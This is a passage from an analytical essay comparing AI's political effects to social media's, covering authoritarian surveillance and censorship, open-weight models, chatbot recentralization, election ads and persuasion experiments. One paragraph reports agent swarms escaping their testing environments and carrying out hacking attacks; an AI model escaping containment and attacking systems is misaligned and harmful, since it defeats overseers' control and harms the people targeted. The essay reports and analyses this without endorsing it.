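AI could make it cheaper for governments to use fear on a mass scale by reducing what they spend on surveillance, even if jailing people remains as expensive. Roberts told Truex that governments had struggled to recruit, train and monitor enough people for surveillance, and that those people might have motives of their own. Pan pointed out that China had cameras everywhere and detained people preventively before generative AI existed. She thinks AI may make this more efficient or let poorer governments do it too, but she does not assume either.

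*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) gives the most detailed reply to the fear of total surveillance. Software that predicts who is dangerous gives people a risk score, and someone must decide what score should lead the police to act. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people, who come to resent the government, but if it is high, real opponents go undetected. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better AI can't solve it, mainly because serious dissidents are rare.

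They imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If that means it catches 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will probably catch all ten, but it will also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one in a thousand people on the list is a threat, so the police must either ignore the list or waste time on it.

Accuracy matters more than Anastasopoulos and Lian allow. They write that "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." More processing power can't make dissidents less rare, but it may well reduce the error rate, which greatly affects the result. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the same system flags about 100 innocent people instead of 10,000. About one in eleven people on the list is then a real threat, and a police force can investigate 110 people. The government may be able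 to achieve this without a better system, by adding a second check. If that check wrongly flags 1% of innocent people and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100. In practice the two checks would share some mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

The calculation also depends on how many people the government is looking for. Amodei worries about a list of everyone who disagrees with the regime, and such people may not be rare. If 100,000 of the million disagree, a system with the original 1% error rates finds about 99,000 of them and wrongly flags about 9,000 others, so more than nine in ten names on the list are correct.

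Anastasopoulos and Lian also make stronger arguments that do not depend on rarity. Once people know what the police are looking for, they change their behavior, for example by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, so a model trained on earlier dissidents misses the current ones. Local officials also hide or inflate alerts depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance. A dictator might buy a system with an advertised error rate of 0.01% and have no reliable way to check that rate.

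The main example is China's "zero covid" policy. A color code on people's phones determined whether they could travel or enter public places, and mistakes could put healthy people in quarantine. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them from traveling to a protest. Demonstrations against the restrictions broke out across the country that November, and the government abruptly relaxed the rules on 7 December. This is good evidence that digital control can provoke a backlash, but weaker evidence that false alarms can. The Henan officials acted deliberately, and the lockdowns confined millions of people who had not been misclassified by software.

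Pan attributes the protests to the large share of people whose daily lives had become worse. She doubts that people will rebel if surveillance harms only a few and most notice less street crime. She has also argued that Chinese officials willingly accept many false alarms to avoid missing a threat. If so, the government can tolerate flagging the 10,000 innocent people, at least for a while. Roberts added that more accurate surveillance might provoke less anger and so last longer.

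### The authoritarian data problem

The rarity of open dissent also makes censorship software harder to train. A model needs examples of subversive posts to learn to recognize them, and a heavily censored country has few, because censors delete them and people are afraid to write them. Roberts described an argument by Eddie Yang, a coauthor of the *Nature* study, that such a model can fail in a crisis, when people suddenly begin saying things that were not in its training data.

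Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, argue that data from democracies can help repressive governments with their AI. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, explains that people in free countries post the kind of material that a dictatorship suppresses, and the dictatorship can collect it to train a better AI censor. This is a new version of the 2017 article's second proposition, in which a dictatorship uses the openness of other countries to improve its censorship.

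Data also flows the other way, from dictatorships into AI that companies in democracies build. Yang notes that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, and the government-backed encyclopedia Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in Chinese Wikipedia. ChatGPT praised Mao more when asked in Chinese why he was a great leader than when asked in English.

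The evidence is stronger for the flow from dictatorships to democracies, which the *Nature* study tested in several ways. For the reverse flow, Yang's essay describes a plausible mechanism but doesn't measure how much foreign data improves a censor. The reverse flow may also be harder to stop. An AI company can filter state media out of its training data, but a democracy can't keep its citizens' public posts from foreign governments without giving up much of its openness.

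### What citizens do with AI

If rivals adapt, citizens should be finding ways to respond to AI. Most of the cases that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe involve resisting AI rather than using it. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and Russian activists painted their faces to confuse facial recognition. The Moscow subway's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019. He took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights and won in 2023, but Russia had already stopped recognizing the court. In Iran, women kept defying the dress code in front of AI cameras, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. The cameras had not kept Iranians at home, but the government survived by shooting people. Amodei worries about a government that no longer needs people to do the shooting.

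The clearest case of people adapting a censored AI system for their own purposes comes from Berg's essay. According to Rosen, Berg cites European researchers who removed the censorship from DeepSeek's model and found that it answered freely about every topic Beijing had tried to suppress. They could do this because DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with the skill can alter a copy. Pan considers this one of the better reasons for optimism, since Chinese companies have mostly released open-weight models while the leading American companies keep theirs closed. But the researchers worked in Europe, where they had nothing to fear from the Chinese police.

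Roberts suggested a more ambitious use. The Chinese government has crushed most independent organizations over the past 15 or 20 years, and AI might do some of the work that used to require one. A few people could use it to search millions of government documents for signs of corruption, or for evidence to use in court against a local government, without meeting in person. She gave no example of anyone who had done this. The choice of model would matter a great deal. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that open models from authoritarian countries may contain hidden constraints that are hard to detect, while activists who use closed American models have to send their data to a company's servers, and those models can become unavailable or too expensive without warning.

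## Where AI differs, and what the precedent can forecast

The clearest difference between AI and social media is that AI is more centralized. Social media gave almost everyone the power to publish, but a few companies own the best AI models, and people increasingly take their questions to those models. Roberts described this to Truex as a "re-centralization" of information. Activists who use a closed model depend on the company that runs it.

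### A few models answer everyone

Roberts compared the leading models to television before cable, when viewers had a handful of channels and critics thought the broadcasters were too powerful and too easy to co-opt. A government can censor chatbots by blocking the foreign ones and giving orders to the companies that remain, whereas censoring social media means dealing with millions of users. Pan worries that people may use the same few models both to write and to learn about the world, which would give whoever controls the models influence over both.

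Recentralization threatens the first proposition of Tucker and colleagues' 2017 article, that social media favors outsiders because it makes broadcasting cheap. If people stop reading what outsiders broadcast and ask a chatbot instead, the advantage passes to the chatbot's owner. The owner's influence is also hard to observe. Podimata and Cen (2025) write in *AI Is Transforming Politics, Much Like Social Media Did* that voters now learn about elections from LLMs "with far less visibility". Journalists can find and report on a misleading post, but people outside the company can't see the answers its chatbot has given to millions of people in private.

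One reply is that chatbots are not yet so central. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. But that figure leaves out people who got information from AI without meaning to. In another survey, about 40% of voters had received election details from an AI summary in their search results, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

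Outsiders can also influence a model by changing the text it draws on. The left-wing group Run for Something has launched a platform that tracks LLM answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite. Its director said, "We're campaigning for the AI vote now." The contingency claim predicts this kind of adaptation, though it works only as long as the companies that own the models allow it.

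Roberts thinks more competition between companies could weaken the centralization, and open-weight models already give people an alternative. For now, recentralization is the most serious difference, because it could change which side the technology tends to benefit.

### Beyond communication

Tucker thinks studying social media was good preparation for studying AI, but in Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?* (2026) he says AI's impact could be "much more dramatic". Kelly Born, who directs the Packard Foundation's democracy program, gives a reason in *Kelly Born on All the Ways AI Is Changing Politics*, an interview with Mounk. She says social media mainly affects communication, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that will reach health, banking, transport, national security and almost everything else. She pictures its effects on democracy as concentric circles, with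 elections at the center, followed by government, political culture, the information ecosystem, the economy, the balance of power between countries and, outermost, threats to human survival.

The 2017 framework mostly concerns political culture and information, but the contingency claim extends fairly well to government. In one of Born's examples, a Stanford group helped San Francisco review thousands of pages of reporting requirements and found that nobody used about 35% of them. In another, from 2013, Michigan used an automated system to screen unemployment benefits, and the system's many errors drove people into bankruptcy. The effects of automation differed largely because of how accurate each system was and what officials let it decide.

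Mounk and Born also describe a kind of flooding in reverse, in which individuals use AI to overwhelm institutions. A department store's lawyers told a contact of Mounk's that they can't keep up with customers' complaints now that chatbots write them so well. Public agencies that must invite comments on new rules may have the same problem. Citizens' AI agents might send objections, and the government's AI agents might screen them.

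The social media precedent is much less useful for forecasting AI's economic effects. If AI replaces a large share of workers, governments might depend less on those workers' taxes and cooperation, and people could lose political power without anyone censoring them. We can't estimate how likely that is from the history of Facebook.

### Governments may go first

"From Liberation to Turmoil" (2017) describes protesters using social media first and autocrats catching up later. AI could reverse that order, because governments already have the cameras, police records and budgets that surveillance requires, and ordinary citizens have no comparable use for a city's camera network.

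The reversal is harder to find in generative AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, so dissidents and police in many countries could try it at about the same time. Pan told Truex that large information operations used to be possible only for well-resourced governments, and that LLMs have opened them to many more actors. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues likewise expect some of AI's largest political effects to come from what it lets lower-capacity actors do (*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, 2026).

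A government that doesn't build its own models also depends on those who do. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to write almost 100 fake news stories under the names of seven invented reporters. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Abdiaziz Ahmed, 2026), the writing was good enough that legitimate outlets published it. Pan made the same point about surveillance: Beijing or the companies could cut off a dictatorship that relies on Chinese or American models.

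The 2017 article's order of events was already doubtful for social media, so a different order for AI would weaken the contingency claim only slightly. A lasting lead by one side, which Amodei fears, would weaken it much more.

### Agents without users

The 2017 framework focuses on who uses a technology and what they want. It includes bots, but those bots followed scripts written by people. AI agents can plan and carry out long tasks themselves. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, David Altman imagines an agent that does in days what once took activists years. It shapes public opinion on migration, drafts a legally sound citizens' initiative for mass deportation, and then runs the signature campaign by targeting sympathetic voters and directing volunteers.

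Altman's agent is alarming, but it mostly fits the framework. Volunteers still have to turn up, citizens have to sign and vote, and a country can change its rules for getting an initiative on the ballot. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) see agents as the latest stage of a computing revolution that has always been "Janus-faced for democracy".

The framework fails when an agent does something nobody asked for. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes the *Atlantic* writer Toluse Olorunnipa on swarms of agents that escaped their testing environments in the summer of 2026 and carried out sophisticated hacking attacks. If such a swarm disrupted an election, it would make no sense to ask which side used it better. Analysts could add the agents to the list of political actors, and courts and opponents would still matter, but experience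 with social media hasn't taught anyone how to predict the agents' goals.

### The record of election forecasts

Before the 2024 elections, many people expected generative AI to do serious damage. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects some of the warnings, including a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and a prediction that "elections get screwed up". In a survey of AI researchers, 79% were significantly or extremely concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion.

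People did use AI in those campaigns. *Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia* (2026) lists chatbots that imitated politicians, animated avatars that softened candidates' images, fake intimate pictures of women running for office, and videos in which dead national leaders endorsed living politicians. Simon and Altay conclude that none of this had the outsized effect forecasters had predicted, and that older problems, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered far more.

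Simon and Altay's explanation starts with the difficulty of persuading voters by any method. Party loyalty, identity and personal circumstances shape most votes before a campaign begins. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments on American general elections, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Nine new experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero. When another team removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they found no effect on turnout, polarization or views of the candidates.

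Simon and his colleagues published a skeptical forecast in 2023, so he can claim to have been right in advance. He relied on decades of research about voters and made little use of the social media precedent. People who reasoned instead from the popular story of 2016, in which Russian bots and fake news swung an election, expected a disaster.

The 2024 US elections were a weak test of AI advertising because campaigns spent so little on it. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, found about $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in that cycle. For the 2026 midterms, the total was $187 million, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

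Republicans then suffered heavy losses. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most, won his Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026) concluded in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads had not worked. The election doesn't quite prove this, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and nobody knows how Republicans would have done with ordinary ads. But the result does rule out the idea that a party can overwhelm its opponents simply by buying many AI ads.

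Chatbots also handled basic facts better than many people feared. Bode and Groome describe an audit in which answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate about 92–95% of the time, though less often in Spanish. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. However, most could not recognize AI-generated images, even ones they had made.

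Some of the worry has since moved from votes to trust. Experts in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) say the real harm may be deeper division and less trust, and Simon himself warns of a steady erosion of trust in institutions in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. They could well be right, because once people know that any video might be fake, they can dismiss real ones too. But this forecast is also safer to make, since trust was already low for other reasons and no election result will show whether the forecast was wrong.

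### Persuasion in experiments

Experiments give a very different impression of AI's power to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 LLMs argue about 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive, and better instructions increased persuasiveness by as much as 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. The most effective methods worked by filling the conversation with information, and they also made the models less accurate.

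The effects can be large by the standards of campaign research. Scaling Laws' *The Persuasion Machine* (2026), an interview with David Rand, one of Hackenburg's coauthors, reports that chatbots moved opposition voters' preferences between candidates by 3–10 points. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured behavior and found that people who discussed a real petition with a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures, so opinion surveys may be a poor guide to what people will do.

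Nyhan, Pan and colleagues do not expect these results to transform politics. They argue that most people will keep consuming little political news and that it will remain difficult to change public opinion durably at scale. In the experiments, researchers pay people to hold a political conversation with one persuader and no opponent. According to the petition study, such engagement may be hard to get outside a paid survey.

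The two positions are compatible because the experiments measure the effect of a persuasive conversation on the people who have one, while the effect on an election also depends on how many people do. Suppose 8% of voters had such a conversation, and it raised their support for a candidate by 5 points on average. The candidate would gain 0.4 points overall, enough to decide only a very close race. The real figure would be lower, since the effect would partly fade and most people ask chatbots for facts such as the date of the election. If the other side's chatbots were equally active, the net gain might be close to zero.

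But the effects cancel out only if there is another side. If 40% of voters relied on one company's model and it favored one candidate with the same effect, the gain would be 2 points, and no rival chatbot would offset it. Pan made a similar distinction to Truex. She isn't very worried about persuasion while many models compete for attention, and considers recentralization much more important. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence of danger from a dominant model than from AI ads.

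### What would count against the claim

The contingency claim implies that rivals will adapt to each other's use of AI, that successful methods will spread to people with opposite aims, and that the same kind of AI will have different effects under different institutions. No one could have used the claim in 2023 to predict whether AI would help or harm democracy on balance, and no one can now.

The prediction about adaptation would be wrong if a government or party gained a clear advantage from AI and its opponents had not narrowed the gap after, say, ten years. It would be wrong even if the opponents lacked access to good models, because the prediction is that rivals find a way to adapt.

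The claim that each side copies the other's methods is easier to check. Groups on the left and the right are both trying to influence chatbots' answers, as the claim predicts. Republicans still run almost all of the AI ads, but this doesn't yet count against the claim, because Democrats have little reason to copy a method that doesn't seem to work. If later research showed that the ads do win votes, and Democrats still avoided them in 2028 and 2032, the claim would be wrong.

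The prediction about institutions is the most useful of the three, because a determinist could accept the other two. Someone who thinks AI favors rulers everywhere can still agree that rulers copy each other and that their opponents try to respond. To test the prediction about institutions, researchers would have to record how independent each country's courts and press are before AI spreads, then see whether these differences predict who gains. If AI strengthened incumbents about equally in countries with and without free institutions, the contingency claim would be wrong on its most important point.

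### The precedent as a lesson for policy

Other writers use social media to argue about what governments should do. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, list five features of social media that harmed society and that they expect AI to repeat in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024):

- **Advertising.** Companies that live on ads will want to place them inside conversations, where users can't easily tell a good answer from a paid one.
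- **Surveillance.** Advertisers pay more for a system that knows its users, and a personal assistant needs to know almost everything.
- **Virality.** AI makes it cheap to produce falsehoods, and to run the fake accounts that spread them.
- **Lock-in.** People will hesitate to leave an assistant that has spent years learning about them.
- **Monopolization.** A few firms become dominant and then use their wealth to block laws that would restrain them.

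Some of this came true quickly. By October 2025, Meta was reportedly preparing to use people's conversations with its AI to target ads on Facebook and Instagram (Kaffee and Pistilli, 2025, *Before AI Exploits Our Chats, Let's Learn from Social Media Mistakes*). The comparison is weaker for lock-in. People stay on Facebook largely because their friends are there, but someone can change chatbots without persuading anyone else to move. The main obstacle to switching is the personal data left behind, and a law could make switching easier by requiring companies to let users take that data with them.

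Schneier and Sanders call the five features double-edged swords, whose danger "comes from who wields the sword", which is close to the contingency claim. They propose stronger antitrust enforcement, disclosure of training data, limits on advertising, and public AI models built by governments. In *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (2025), they add that courts should apply existing laws to AI, Congress should protect privacy, and states could tax AI companies to pay for the harm they cause. They also say individuals can choose public models such as Switzerland's Apertus.

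*AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (Jackson and Woolley, 2025) makes longer-term predictions. It predicts that efforts to replace political communication with AI may erode representative democracy, that AI may concentrate wealth and power until only the façade of democracy remains, and that economic trends may starve the remaining sources of trustworthy information. The quiet election results of 2024 and 2026 are weak evidence against these predictions, since all three processes could continue for years without changing who wins an election. The paper also recommends that policymakers rely less on the views of people in the industry.

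All four writers assume that early rules can change the outcome. That can only be true if the technology doesn't fix the result, and the *Journal of Democracy*'s summary of Jackson and Woolley's essay calls AI's effects "a matter of choice, not fate". The case for early rules also depends on a separate claim, that change becomes harder with time. If societies could repair the damage just as easily later, they could wait and see what AI does. Schneier and Sanders wrote in 2024 that "it's not too late", and in 2025 they urged action before power consolidates.

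Some evidence suggests that rules change what companies do. Sanders and Schneier note that American firms work hard to limit data collection and obtain consent for users in the European Union, which has a comprehensive privacy law, but not for users at home. It's much harder to show that early rules would have made social media better for democracy, because no large democracy regulated Facebook strictly in its first years. The clearest case of early control is China, which blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009 and kept its own platforms obedient. Its early rules greatly changed the outcome there, to the government's benefit.
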